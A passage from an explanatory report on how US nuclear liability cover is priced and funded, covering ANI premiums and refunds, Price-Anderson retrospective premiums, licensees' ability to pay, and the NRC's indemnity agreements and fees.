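ANI insured 98 reactors at 58 sites in 2019, and only one claim in its history, Three Mile Island, came from a major accident. A car insurer, by contrast, sees thousands of accidents a year and can estimate both their frequency and their cost. In its draft, the NRC concludes that "actuarial assessments are not possible" and that insurers must rely on underwriting judgment. The situation had hardly changed since 1957, because the industry still had few losses and few sites across which to spread them.

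Low claims so far are weak evidence that future claims will be low, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure blamed for it. Some claims in the 2010s concerned exposures in the 1960s.

Butler described the early rating as largely "flying by the seat of your pants." The pools' committees looked for other valuable property that was unlikely to suffer a loss, such as New York's suspension bridges and large ocean liners, but these comparisons did not settle the rate. They then considered the fee banks charge to keep a loan ready for a customer who may never need it. That fee was 0.25 to 0.5 per cent a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools' quotations for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000.

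McClure repeated the comparison with bank fees in 1968, but he miscalculated the minimum premium for minor facilities, $18,750 for $74 million of cover, as 0.253 per cent of the sum insured. It was 0.025 per cent, a tenth of the lowest bank fee. His broader point was that the insurers wanted a return for putting large sums at risk even if they thought a loss almost impossible. That holds for power reactors, whose minimum was 0.1 per cent.

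McClure also noted that the underwriters worked hard to charge similar reactors similar amounts, but after eleven years did not know whether premiums as a whole were too high or too low. ANI still describes its aim as fair prices "on a comparative risk basis". Its staff may well be able to tell that one site is more hazardous than another without knowing how likely an accident is at either.

More formal methods still required judgment. In *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology* (1992), ANI's staff described an approach, developed with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that helped the engineers decide where to look for risk. The staff called it "primarily qualitative".

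### The Industry Credit Rating Plan

ANI cannot know in advance whether its premiums are too high, so it refunds part of them later. Under the Industry Credit Rating Plan, it puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve fund, which it may use only for claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25 per cent pays for administration, engineering, state taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. ANI holds each year's reserve for ten years, then refunds whatever remains after claims from the whole industry.

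The refund for a given year is

refund = (reserve premiums paid that year ÷ reserve premiums paid over the ten years) × balance of the fund

McClure showed how the refund on premiums paid in 1958 was calculated. Policyholders put $243,480 into the reserve that year, which was 2.04 per cent of the $11,912,200 put in from 1958 to 1967. They received the same share of the $11,801,093 in the fund, which came to $241,209, or 99 per cent of what they had put in.

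A claim against one plant reduces every policyholder's refund by the same percentage. Each refund pays out only part of the fund, so a large claim also lowers refunds for many years. Policyholders never owe a surcharge under the plan. If claims emptied the fund, ANI's members would have to pay the rest.

The pools created the plan so they could build up money for a catastrophe without paying tax on it. The government would have taxed unspent premiums as income, but the pools and the Internal Revenue Service agreed that the reserve would be exempt because it could never become the insurers' property. Butler regarded correcting excessive prices as a secondary benefit. The insurers do keep the investment income on the fund, which makes up about half of their earnings from the business.

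Refunds have varied widely:

| Year of premium | Year of refund | Paid into the reserve | Refunded | Share of the reserve refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1989 | $15.1 million | $9.1 million | 60 per cent |
| 1989 | 1999 | $53.4 million | $11.5 million | 21 per cent |
| 1999 | 2009 | $26.7 million | $22.0 million | 82 per cent |
| 2008 | 2018 | $57.6 million | $53.2 million | 92 per cent |
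| All years, 1957 to 2008 | 1967 to 2018 | $1,257 million | $782 million | 62 per cent |

Policyholders paid $1.68 billion in premiums for the years 1957 to 2008, including the part that ANI did not reserve, and got back 47 per cent. Kate Fowler, who heads WTW's nuclear business and interviewed Breitmaier, thought these refunds probably make ANI's cover the cheapest of any nuclear pool in the world per dollar insured. Fowler arranges such insurance for clients, so her opinion is not neutral.

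In 1968 some insurers wanted the fund to grow until it could pay for one total loss, then $74 million. The larger utilities objected to having so much of their money tied up. If ANI still uses the formula McClure described, the 2018 refund implies that the fund held about $645 million just before the refund, more than the $450 million limit. In that case, money the utilities had already paid could have covered a first full-limit loss, and the member insurers' own capital would have been at risk mainly in a second.

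### What the claims have cost

ANI's members had paid very little when McClure wrote, with losses and expenses of $112,000 over the first ten years. By the end of 2018 the pool had handled 243 incidents, spent about $371 million investigating and defending claims, and paid claimants roughly $150 million. Together, these two sums are about a fifth of the $2.5 billion that policyholders had paid in premiums.

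These totals include the $71 million for Three Mile Island. The insurers opened a claims office there within 24 hours of the governor's advice to evacuate and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. Other lawsuits continued until 2003.

Personal injury suits multiplied after the Three Mile Island accident. ANI attributed the increase partly to the jury's award of punitive damages in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a suit over plutonium contamination. Most of the later cases alleged harm from low-level radiation over many years, often within NRC limits. Ten class actions cost nearly $291 million to handle, 78 per cent of all claims-handling expenses. The insurers spent nearly $15 on defence for every dollar they paid to claimants, excluding Three Mile Island and one case in which the insured companies settled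 with hundreds of people over ANI's objection.

ANI considers the money it spent defending class actions worthwhile because most of them had no legal basis. It also worries that courts may allow new kinds of claims. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cook v. Rockwell* that people near a nuclear site could sue under ordinary state nuisance law when the harm fell short of a "nuclear incident" under the Price-Anderson Act. For a typical year, ANI mostly estimates the cost of lawsuits, which depends on judges and lawyers as well as on how safely operators run their reactors.

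ANI's figures cast some doubt on the NRC draft's statement that prices rose "only modestly" after Three Mile Island. Total premiums rose from $20.3 million in 1979 to $55.4 million in 1986, although the maximum cover stayed at $160 million after its 1979 increase. New reactors explain part of the rise, and the spread of lawsuits may explain some of the rest.

### What the premium implies about accidents

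An insurer that only wanted to cover its losses would charge the amount insured multiplied by the yearly chance of paying it. For a site with one reactor in 2025, the premium as a share of the cover was

$1.1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.22 per cent

At that rate, premiums would pay for one full-limit loss about every 455 years. The 2019 figures give the same result because the premium and the coverage have each risen by about 11 per cent since then.

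But ANI cannot spend all of that money on claims, and it later refunds some of what it reserves. The table adjusts for both, first using the average refund for premiums paid from 1957 to 2008 and then using the 2018 refund.

| Part of the $1.1 million counted | Dollars a year | Share of $500 million | Would pay for one full-limit loss about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole premium | $1,100,000 | 0.22 per cent | 455 years |
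| The 75 per cent that ANI reserves for claims | $825,000 | 0.165 per cent | 606 years |
| What remains after a 62 per cent refund | $312,000 | 0.062 per cent | 1,600 years |
| What remains after a 92 per cent refund | $63,000 | 0.013 per cent | 7,900 years |

The same premium can support figures that differ 17-fold. Refunds belong in the calculation only while no catastrophe happens, because a full-limit loss would use up most of the fund and could stop refunds for years. ANI paid most of the money it has kept from past reserves to lawyers and to claimants in smaller cases, so the last two rows reflect litigation costs more than the chance of a major accident.

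If each site had a full-limit loss once in 455 years, the 58 sites ANI insured in 2019 would together have one about every eight years. No policy has had a full-limit loss since the pool insured its first reactor in 1958. That record is too short to establish the true rate, but it suggests that one in 455 years is much too high.

The premium could also be read as a fee for keeping money available. At 0.22 per cent, it is slightly below the lowest fee that banks charged in the 1950s for keeping a loan ready. The similarity may be a coincidence, since ANI no longer explains its prices this way, but such a fee would be hard to tell apart from a premium based on accident risk.

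Even if ANI had perfect information, its premium would be a poor measure of the danger a reactor poses. ANI pays at most $500 million, whether an accident causes $500 million or $50 billion in damage, so it has no reason to estimate how far damage could exceed that limit.

Competition does not correct the price either, because a utility that thinks the premium too high has no rival insurer to turn to. The Industry Credit Rating Plan partly makes up for this by refunding reserves that are not used for claims. The refunds exclude the quarter of the premium that ANI keeps from the start, $275,000 in this example, and the investment income on the rest. If the fund earned 4 per cent a year, the $825,000 reserved from a single premium would earn the insurers about $396,000 before ANI refunded any of it.

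## How retrospective premiums fund the secondary layer

The secondary layer pays once claims from an accident exceed the $500 million policy on the damaged plant. Congress set its terms in section 170(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC turned them into licence conditions, and ANI would collect the money from the owners of all the large reactors.

### From accident to bill

ANI runs the secondary layer through one master policy for the whole industry. The NRC keeps the master policy, and each reactor joins through a certificate. The policy form in *Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the procedure in more detail than the Act does, but its dollar amounts date from the late 1970s, and ANI may have changed other terms since.

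ANI does not have to wait until the first $500 million has gone. Congress allowed it to charge premiums once liability "exceeds or appears likely to exceed" the primary layer. ANI estimates the total cost of the accident, subtracts what the primary policies will pay, and treats the remainder as "excess losses". These include the cost of investigating and defending claims as well as payments to victims. It then divides the excess losses among the reactors:

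premium for one reactor = excess losses × (that reactor's maximum premium ÷ all the reactors' maximum premiums added together)

Every reactor has the same maximum premium, so with 95 reactors in the plan, each reactor's share is one ninety-fifth. The formula would also work with unequal maximums, which the NRC could set until 1988.

ANI bills each licensee and must allow at least 60 days for payment. At least once a year it reviews its estimate, then asks for more or returns any surplus. It must keep the premiums apart from its other assets and spend them only on excess losses. Licensees benefit from any interest the premiums earn, whereas ANI's members keep the investment income on the primary layer's reserves. ANI sends the NRC its estimates and calculations, but the form does not require the NRC to approve them.

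A licensee that leaves the plan after an accident by cancelling its certificate must still pay the retrospective premium. The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same share as everyone else, on top of whatever it must spend on its own plant.

### The caps and how they rise

For each reactor, a licensee owes at most $158.026 million per accident, and at most $24.714 million of that in any calendar year. A licensee that owed the maximum would pay the full yearly amount for six years and the remaining $9.7 million in the seventh. The yearly cap protects reactor owners but delays the money for victims.

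If claims and approved legal costs exceed both layers, each licensee also owes a surcharge of up to 5 per cent of the cap, or $7.9 million per reactor, which raises the maximum for one accident to $165.9 million per reactor. Once a court finds that liability from an accident may exceed the legal limit, it decides which legal costs the fund may pay. Under the U.S. Code, it may approve only reasonable costs, and only for parties that have litigated in good faith, made no frivolous arguments and avoided needless duplication and delay.

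The NRC must raise both caps in line with consumer prices at least once in every five-year period. The table shows the caps that Congress set and the adjustments the NRC has made since 2005. The amounts for 2008 and 2013 come from World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* (2013).

| Year | Most per reactor for one accident | Most per reactor in one year | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
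| 1975 | $5 million | Left to the NRC | Congress |
| 1988 | $63 million | $10 million | Congress |
| 2005 | $95.8 million | $15 million | Congress |
| 2008 | $111.9 million | $17.5 million | NRC |
| 2013 | $121.3 million | $19.0 million | NRC |
| 2018 | $131.1 million | $20.5 million | NRC |
| 2023 | $158.0 million | $24.7 million | NRC |

The yearly cap stayed at $10 million from 1988 to 2005 because Congress had not linked it to inflation. Since 2005 the yearly and total caps have risen together, so paying the maximum takes seven calendar years.

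The NRC's rule *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current caps and took effect on 5 October 2023. As with the primary layer, the agency did not invite public comment.

The NRC's explanation of the calculation contains a mistake. The agency wrote that prices had risen by 24.44 per cent between March 2019 and April 2023, from an index of 243.801 to one of 303.363. But the caps rose by only 20.6 per cent:

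$158.026 million ÷ $131.056 million = 1.206

That matches the rise in the index since May 2018, when it was 251.588. The NRC used that month for its previous adjustment, so the caps appear to be right and the explanation wrong. If the NRC had applied the percentage it printed, each reactor's cap would be about $163.1 million and the whole layer would be about $480 million larger. A comment period might have caught the error, although it would not have changed the caps.

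Congress counted the five-year periods from 20 August 2003, so the next adjustment is due by 20 August 2028. The NRC published its 2008, 2018 and 2023 adjustments two to six weeks after each period ended, so the next could also come slightly late.

### The same charge for every reactor

Each reactor's share is the same, whatever its size, site or safety record. In the NRC's draft report to Congress, the licensees' own damage estimates ranged from $6.05 billion for Nine Mile Point 1, a rural reactor in New York State, to $56.8 billion for Fermi 2, in a more built-up part of Michigan. After an accident anywhere in the country, the owners of these two reactors would owe the same amount. ANI rates each reactor's hazards for the primary layer but does not use those ratings for the secondary layer.

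The yearly fee that licensees pay ANI for the secondary layer is also flat. In 2019 it was $30,000 per reactor, or about $3 million from the 99 reactors then in the plan. The fee covers administration, including emergency training, and ANI's promise to advance a limited sum if some licensees do not pay. Licensees carry the risk of an accident among themselves, so the fee does not cover it. The owner of a single reactor paid an average of $987,000 that year for its first $450 million of cover, and $30,000 for access to roughly $13 billion more.

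Reactor size affects retrospective premiums because the Code of Federal Regulations counts a cluster of 100 to 300 MWe units at one site as a single reactor, up to a total of 1,300 MWe. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120 MWe reactors, whose owner would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million.

Counting a cluster of small reactors as one reactor prevents its owner from owing several times as much as the owner of one large reactor with similar output. It also treats some plants of equal capacity differently. The owner of four 300 MWe units would owe one share, while the owner of two 600 MWe reactors would owe two. Because the owner of a cluster pays only one share, the cluster adds less to the fund for victims of accidents elsewhere than the same number of separate reactors would.

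### Two losses worked through

Suppose that an accident costs $3 billion, including approved legal costs, that the primary policy pays its full $500 million and that all 95 reactors' licensees pay what they owe. The excess is $2.5 billion, so the premium for each reactor is

$2.5 billion ÷ 95 = $26.3 million

Each licensee would owe $26.3 million per reactor, which is a sixth of the cap for one accident but slightly more than the cap for one year, so it would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. The first year's premiums would total $2.35 billion. Together with the primary policy, they would provide about $2.85 billion, the largest loss the system could cover without collecting premiums in a second year.

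Now suppose the accident costs $20 billion. Equal shares of the $19.5 billion excess would be $205 million per reactor, well above the cap.

| | $3 billion loss | $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer pays | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Excess losses | $2.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Equal share per reactor before the cap | $26.3 million | $205.3 million |
| Premium per reactor | $26.3 million | $158.0 million |
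| Surcharge per reactor | None | $7.9 million |
| Total from both layers, without the surcharge | $3 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Total with the surcharge | $3 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Calendar years of payment | 2 | 7 |
| Claims without funding | None | $3.7 billion |

In the larger case, ANI would collect about $2.35 billion in each of the first six years and the remainder in the seventh. If the yearly cap on premiums leaves too little to pay valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance or, to the extent Congress has already approved it, borrow from the Treasury. Premiums from later years repay the loan with interest.

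If a loss uses up the whole layer, the interest reduces the money available to victims, because it comes out of the same capped premiums. At 4 per cent interest, seven years of premiums totalling $15.0 billion could repay an initial advance of only about $13.5 billion. Paying victims at once would therefore leave them about $1.5 billion less in total, unless Congress added money.

The limit also depends on how many "nuclear incidents" an accident counts as. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors at one site released radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, assuming a separate round of premiums for each reactor. But the master policy form treats harm from material released by several reactors as one "common nuclear occurrence", which appears to keep the limit at $16.3 billion. No court has yet had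 to choose between the two readings.

If the accident counted as three incidents, each licensee could owe $74 million per reactor in a single year. The NRC may reduce the yearly charge when several incidents happen in the same calendar year, but it must collect the difference later, with interest.

### When claims exceed every layer

ANI, a licensee or anyone else with an interest in the accident can ask the federal district court to decide whether claims may exceed the limit of liability. If the court finds that they may, it must approve any payments beyond about $2.4 billion, which is 15 per cent of the current limit. The two layers could provide more than that in the first year, so the court might have to act within months.

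ANI and others may submit their own plans for dividing the money alongside the NRC's. In its plan, the NRC must allocate amounts to personal injury, property damage and latent injuries, such as cancers that may appear years later, and decide which groups of claimants to pay first if a fair division requires it. The Act leaves these judgments to the NRC, but the court may change the plan or adopt a different one. In the $20 billion example, an even division would give claimants about 81 cents on the dollar. Setting money aside for future cancers would reduce the early payments to everyone else.

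Congress has laid down a procedure for keeping its promise to consider further compensation:

1. The NRC surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress, the courts and the public.
2. Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President sends Congress an estimate of the damage above the limit, one or more plans for full compensation, and suggestions for raising the money.
3. The Senate has 60 days of continuous session to pass a resolution approving a plan. It may debate the resolution for no more than ten hours and may not amend it.

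Nobody has used this procedure. Approving a plan would not in itself provide the money. Congress could appropriate it from general tax revenue, but it also reserved the right to pass a revenue measure that applies to the licensees. The liability limit therefore protects reactor owners from lawsuits but not from a later tax. Recovering the whole $3.7 billion shortfall this way would take about $39 million more from each reactor.

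Under a treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, other member countries would also contribute up to about $57 million after an accident in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is about 1.5 per cent of the shortfall in the example.

### Whether licensees could afford the premiums

The secondary layer holds no money before an accident, so its value depends on whether licensees could pay their premiums afterward. The NRC has examined this several times with a method that Ronald Melicher, a professor at the University of Colorado, devised for the agency in 1976.

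The analyst starts with a licensee's pre-tax earnings in a recent year and subtracts an assumed premium for each reactor it owns, counting part-ownership as a fraction. After applying the company's tax rate, the analyst recalculates its earnings per share, its return on shareholders' equity and its interest coverage:

interest coverage = (net income + interest expense) ÷ interest expense

The NRC treats a ratio below 2 as a sign of hardship. It also checks whether the company's cash from operations, after dividends, would cover the premium.

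| Study | Accounts used | Licensees | Result for yearly premiums per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1975 | 4 | All could pay $5 million without undue stress |
| 1979 | 1978 | 4 | $10 million was manageable, $20 million marginal |
| 1983 | 1981 | 4 | $10 million had little effect, $50 million caused serious difficulty |
| 1998 | 1996 | 4 | $50 million had little effect, $150 million was unacceptable |
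| 2020 | 2018 | 8 | Seven of the eight could afford somewhere between $20 million and $50 million |

These studies probably influenced the law. After the 1979 study, the NRC recommended a yearly maximum of $10 million, and Congress adopted that figure in 1988.

The four companies in the early studies owned only a small part of the industry's reactors, so for 2020 the NRC chose eight companies of varied size. Some sold power at regulated prices and others in competitive markets. The table shows their interest coverage with no premium, with a premium of $20 million per reactor (close to the yearly cap at the time), and with a premium of $50 million.

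| Licensee | Reactors owned | No premium | $20 million per reactor | $50 million per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy | 9.4 | 2.26 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Evergy | 0.9 | 2.95 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Exelon | 17.4 | 2.36 | 2.15 | 1.83 |
| FirstEnergy | 4 | 2.21 | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| Public Service Enterprise Group | 3.1 | 4.02 | 3.92 | 3.77 |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | 2 | −6.36 | −6.38 | −6.42 |
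| Tennessee Valley Authority | 7 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| Xcel | 3 | 2.80 | 2.73 | 2.61 |

A company's number of reactors mattered more than its size. Exelon had the highest revenue of the eight, but a premium of $50 million per reactor would have cost it almost $870 million in one year. An insolvent utility may still be able to pay. PG&E lost $6.8 billion in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following January, but its operations still generated $4.75 billion of cash, more than a hundred times the $40 million it would have owed at $20 million for each of its two reactors.

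The NRC's conclusion that FirstEnergy could not have paid even $5 million per reactor from its cash flow cannot be right. The charge would have cost the company $20 million before tax, yet in the NRC's calculation its cash flow fell by $340 million, from $325 million to minus $15 million. The NRC seems to have compared the net income in FirstEnergy's accounts with a lower figure it calculated from the company's pre-tax earnings. If it had used the same starting point throughout, FirstEnergy would have had about $270 million left even after paying $20 million per reactor. The same error largely explains the drop in interest coverage shown in the table.

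A similar mismatch made a $5 million premium appear to cut Evergy's earnings per share by 16 per cent, when it would have taken less than 1 per cent of the company's profit. The study was too pessimistic on these points.

The method may have been too optimistic in other ways. The NRC acknowledged that it tests a single year, although a severe accident would require seven years of payments, and that earnings per share depend partly on how many shares a company chooses to issue. The method also uses figures from years without a nuclear disaster. After Fukushima, Japan had to replace the power from its idled nuclear plants. A severe American accident could likewise lead the NRC to close similar reactors, and lenders might become reluctant to finance their owners just as the premiums fell due. The analysts did not include the income owners would lose from such closures.

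The current annual cap of $24.7 million is about a fifth higher than the one the NRC considered in 2020. It is still near the bottom of the range the agency thought most licensees could afford.

### When a licensee does not pay

The NRC does not rely only on these studies. When it issues a licence, and every year afterwards, the licensee must show that it could pay its premiums. Section 140.21 of the rules allows several forms of proof:

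- a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay if the licensee does not
- a letter of credit from a bank
- a revolving credit or term loan arrangement
- government securities held in escrow
- a certified financial statement showing that enough cash would be available within three months
- another guarantee that the NRC approves

Most licensees show that their operations produce enough cash to pay the retrospective premiums. This is probably the cheapest option, since it ties up no money and requires no guarantee from a bank or insurer. It is also the weakest, because it describes the company's finances before an accident and gives the NRC no funds to draw on afterwards.

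The NRC may reduce a licensee's yearly premium if the licensee operates more than one reactor and paying the full amount that year would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers. The licensee must pay the difference later, with interest at a rate based on the government's borrowing costs. The hardship provision does not cover companies with only one reactor.

A licensee that fails to pay its retrospective premium owes interest under the policy form at three percentage points above the average yield on utility bonds. ANI's members then cover part of the shortfall. In 2020 they were prepared to advance up to $30 million for one accident and $60 million for more than one, and the defaulting licensees would have to repay them with interest.

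That backing does not seem to have grown since the 1970s. The old policy form gives a limit of $23.25 million for the larger of the two insurance pools that then existed. That pool wrote 77.5 per cent of the cover, which implies $30 million for both. This would have paid the full premiums of six reactors at the time, at $5 million each, but is less than a fifth of today's maximum premium for one. If a company with as many reactors as Exelon had in 2018 stopped paying, the missing premiums could reach $429 million a year. Under the form, ANI's members also owe nothing for a licensee that was already insolvent when the damage occurred.

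Section 140.22 requires every licensee in the secondary layer to sign an agreement under which the NRC pays any retrospective premiums the licensee does not, and the licensee reimburses the NRC. The agency has no fund for this, so it would have to ask Congress for the money or borrow from the Treasury. Taxpayers would therefore cover a large default until the NRC recovered the debt.

A licensee that tells ANI it will not pay its retrospective premium must immediately send the NRC its financial statements. Once the NRC has paid on its behalf, the government gains a lien, or legal claim, on all of the licensee's property until it settles the debt. If the NRC decides that the company can afford to repay and it does not do so within 120 days of being told, the agency will move to suspend its licence for 30 days and may then terminate it. Suspending only companies that the NRC thinks can pay makes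 sense because a closed reactor earns nothing towards the debt.

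## What the NRC promises in an indemnity agreement and what it charges

The NRC's promise to pay a defaulting licensee's retrospective premiums is part of a longer contract called the indemnity agreement. The main promise in that contract, which dates from 1957, is that the government will pay public liability claims that exceed a licensee's financial protection, up to a fixed sum. Smaller reactors depend on this promise, while large operating reactors no longer benefit from it, though their owners must still sign the agreement. In return, the NRC collects a yearly fee, which is the only charge the agency itself makes for carrying risk.

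### The terms of the contract

Each indemnity agreement is between a licensee and the NRC. Reactor owners who buy insurance sign the version in *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Federal agencies, non-profit educational institutions, plutonium plants and licensees that rely on their own money each have their own form. If the NRC wants different terms for one licensee, it must first publish a notice in the Federal Register.

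The NRC agrees to "indemnify and hold harmless" the licensee and any other person who may be liable, so a company that supplied a faulty valve has the same protection as the operator. The agency starts to pay when total liability exceeds the licensee's financial protection. That threshold falls if earlier claims have used up some of the insurance. For example, if a licensee must carry $55.5 million and past claims have cut its policy by $5 million, the agency would start paying at $50.5 million until the insurers restore the limit.

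The agreement has the same exclusions as the Act's definition of public liability, but it also covers one kind of loss that is not a liability, which is accident contamination of property that a liable company owns away from the site. The NRC pays the company what it would have owed had the property belonged to someone else.

Under the U.S. Code, the indemnity does not pay for investigating or defending claims. The licensee's insurance does, but universities need not carry insurance, and the Act is unclear about who pays their legal costs when they settle. Doane (2021), the NRC's executive director, recommended in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* that the agency ask Congress to confirm its view that the indemnity does not cover universities' legal costs in settlements. The NRC made the same request in its previous report.

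The agreement takes effect when the NRC licenses the reactor to operate or allows the owner to store fresh fuel at the site, whichever comes first. It ends when the last licence expires and all the radioactive material has left the site. A closed plant that still stores its used fuel therefore remains under the agreement.

### What the licensee must do in return

The licensee must keep its financial protection in force until the material is gone, even if the NRC revokes its licence, unless the NRC allows it to end or reduce the cover. If claims reduce the limit of its policy, the licensee must promptly ask its insurers to restore it. If they have not done so after 90 days, the NRC may order the licensee to provide the missing amount in another form.

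The licensee also waives some legal defences in advance, for itself and everyone else the agreement covers. These waivers put into effect the special rules for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, a severe release that the NRC has formally declared to be one. After that declaration, a defendant cannot argue that it was careful, that the victim was careless or that an unforeseeable event was to blame. It also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. It can still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. The waivers do not help people who caused the accident deliberately, employees entitled to workers' compensation for an injury at the site, or anyone seeking punitive damages.

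Once the NRC decides that the government will probably have to pay, it may require its approval for every settlement. It may also have the Attorney General take over the defence of a lawsuit, in which case the licensee must help.

The indemnity agreement contains no safety conditions. ANI's standard policy, which the NRC reproduces in Part 140, lets the insurers ask a licensee to correct an unduly dangerous condition and suspend cover if the licensee refuses. The suspension starts at midnight on the next business day after the NRC receives notice. The NRC has no such right, and it must pay claims even if the licensee has broken its own promises or gone bankrupt. This protects victims, who have no control over the licensee's conduct. The NRC can still act against a dangerous plant through the plant's licence, but it cannot withdraw the indemnity or charge more for it.

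### Who still has federal cover

The indemnity depends on how much financial protection (F) the NRC requires. For one accident, the most the government would pay is

indemnity = the lower of $500 million and ($560 million − F)

and nothing once F reaches $560 million. The first $60 million of required cover therefore leaves the indemnity at its maximum, and each further dollar reduces it by a dollar. The amounts below come from the draft report to Congress that Hanson approved, with the current requirement for large reactors.

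| Licensee | Financial protection required | Federal indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency with a reactor below 100 MWe | None | $500 million |
| Non-profit educational institution | None | $500 million, above the first $250,000 of liability |
| Other reactors up to 10 MWt | $1 million to $2.5 million | $500 million |
| Other reactors above 10 MWt and below 100 MWe | $4.5 million to $74 million | $486 million to $500 million |
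| Plutonium plant | $200 million | $360 million |
| Closed large reactor with an exemption | $100 million | $460 million |
| Large reactor in operation | $500 million, plus about $15 billion in the secondary layer | None |

Universities get the most generous terms because the government takes on nearly all the risk of their reactors. They must cover the first $250,000 of liability themselves, but the NRC does not require them to carry insurance for it.

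The indemnity could also return to commercial power stations if companies build them from small reactors. The government could owe $486 million or more after a severe accident at a station of ten 90 MWe reactors, but would owe nothing after one at a single 900 MWe reactor. Doane acknowledged that small reactors might be required to have too little financial protection, particularly if one event damaged several of them. The NRC's staff concluded that the agency could correct this through its own rules, without new legislation.

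### Why the owners of large reactors still sign

The NRC requires operators of large reactors to sign an indemnity agreement because it contains the NRC's guarantee of their retrospective premiums and their promise to repay whatever the NRC pays under that guarantee. The agreement also binds them to the waivers of defences and requires them to keep their insurance after their reactors shut down.

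The indemnity can return when a large reactor closes. Once the fuel is permanently out of the reactor, the owner may apply for an exemption that lowers its required insurance to $100 million and releases it from the secondary layer. The formula then gives $460 million of federal cover ($560 million − $100 million). According to the draft that Hanson approved, a closed reactor is much less likely to have an accident that would require this money.

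Something similar may happen before a reactor starts. An owner that is only storing fresh fuel must carry $1 million of cover, and the formula gives an indemnity of $500 million. According to the draft, however, a new licensee has no indemnity until it is allowed to load fuel and operate. That does not seem to match the start date in the NRC's rules, but the difference probably matters little because fresh fuel poses little danger to the public.

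Signing an indemnity agreement may also affect what victims can claim. Congress barred punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, where the government must make payments under such an agreement. District courts have disagreed about whether the ban protects every company with an agreement or only those for which the government would pay. Under the broader reading, signing would shield a large reactor's owner from punitive damages even though the indemnity is worth nothing to the owner. Doane recommended that Congress settle the question.

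If the number of large reactors fell, less money would be available to victims, but the government would still owe nothing under its indemnity agreements with the rest. With $500 million of primary cover, even one reactor contributing $158 million to the secondary layer would bring the total to $658 million, well above the $560 million at which the indemnity falls to zero.

Parts of the standard form are decades out of date. It still contains the 1988 caps of $63 million and $10 million on retrospective premiums, and its provisions for an accident involving several sites are based on insurers offering at most $200 million. The parties agree to amend their contract whenever the law or the NRC's rules require it, so the old figures should not limit what a licensee owes.

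### The fee

Congress set the fee in 1957 at $30 a year for each 1,000 kilowatts of heat, or $30 per MWt, and has never changed the rate. The U.S. Code lets the NRC charge commercial reactors less as their financial protection rises above $60 million, but no licensee may pay less than $100. The NRC adopted a sliding scale in 1977, which is still in force in eCFR's *General Provisions*:

| Federal indemnity | Yearly fee per MWt |
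|---|---|
| $400 million to $500 million | $30 |
| $300 million to $399 million | $24 |
| $200 million to $299 million | $18 |
| $100 million to $199 million | $12 |
| $1 million to $99 million | $6 |

Only the top row now applies, because a small reactor needs at most $74 million of insurance, which keeps its indemnity at $486 million or more, and an operating large reactor has no indemnity. The NRC wrote the lower rows when the indemnity for large reactors was shrinking. In 1978, when $105 million of indemnity remained, a 3,000 MWt reactor would have owed $36,000 a year, at $12 per MWt.

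Take the hypothetical 250 MWt power reactor that needed $55.5 million of insurance under the population formula. Its indemnity is $500 million, so its fee is

$30 × 250 = $7,500 a year

Near a large city, the same reactor would need $74 million of insurance and would have $486 million of indemnity, but the fee would still be $7,500.

A 1 MWt university reactor would owe $30 at this rate, so it pays the $100 minimum. A 10 MWt university reactor would pay $300.

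Other licensees pay flat amounts. The operator of a plutonium plant pays $5,000 a year. The owner of a large reactor pays $1,000 if it uses a certified financial statement to show that it could pay its retrospective premiums, and otherwise at least $100. A company that builds reactors of up to 313 megawatts for sale and runs them briefly at its own site before delivery pays $100 for each reactor operating there at the same time. Owners of closed reactors can receive $460 million of federal cover for free, because their fee depends on rated capacity, which the NRC removes from their licences.

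### The fee beside ANI's premium

The table compares these fees with ANI's average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor. The row for a 3,000 MWt reactor is hypothetical, because operating reactors of that size no longer have an indemnity.

| Cover | Yearly charge | Amount of cover | Charge per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI's primary policy, one large reactor | $1,100,000 | $500 million | $2,200 |
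| Indemnity at the full rate, 3,000 MWt reactor | $90,000 | $500 million | $180 |
| Indemnity, 250 MWt power reactor | $7,500 | $500 million | $15 |
| Indemnity, plutonium plant | $5,000 | $360 million | $14 |
| NRC's guarantee of premiums, large reactor | $1,000 | $158 million | $6 |
| Indemnity, 1 MWt university reactor | $100 | $500 million | $0.20 |

ANI charges nearly 150 times as much per dollar of coverage as the NRC charges the 250 MWt reactor. Much of that gap exists because the reactors ANI insures are usually about ten times as powerful. A 3,000 MWt reactor charged the full federal rate would still pay only about a twelfth of ANI's price.

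Federal cover should also cost less than ANI's because ANI pays from the first dollar of a claim, while the government pays only after the insurance runs out. ANI's 1968 prices, which McClure recorded, allow a closer comparison. The pools then charged a power reactor at least $1,000 for each million dollars of cover, including the last million below the $74 million maximum, where federal cover began. For a 250 MWt reactor with $74 million of insurance, the statutory rate for federal cover worked out at about $15 per million, roughly a sixty-fifth of the insurers' minimum.

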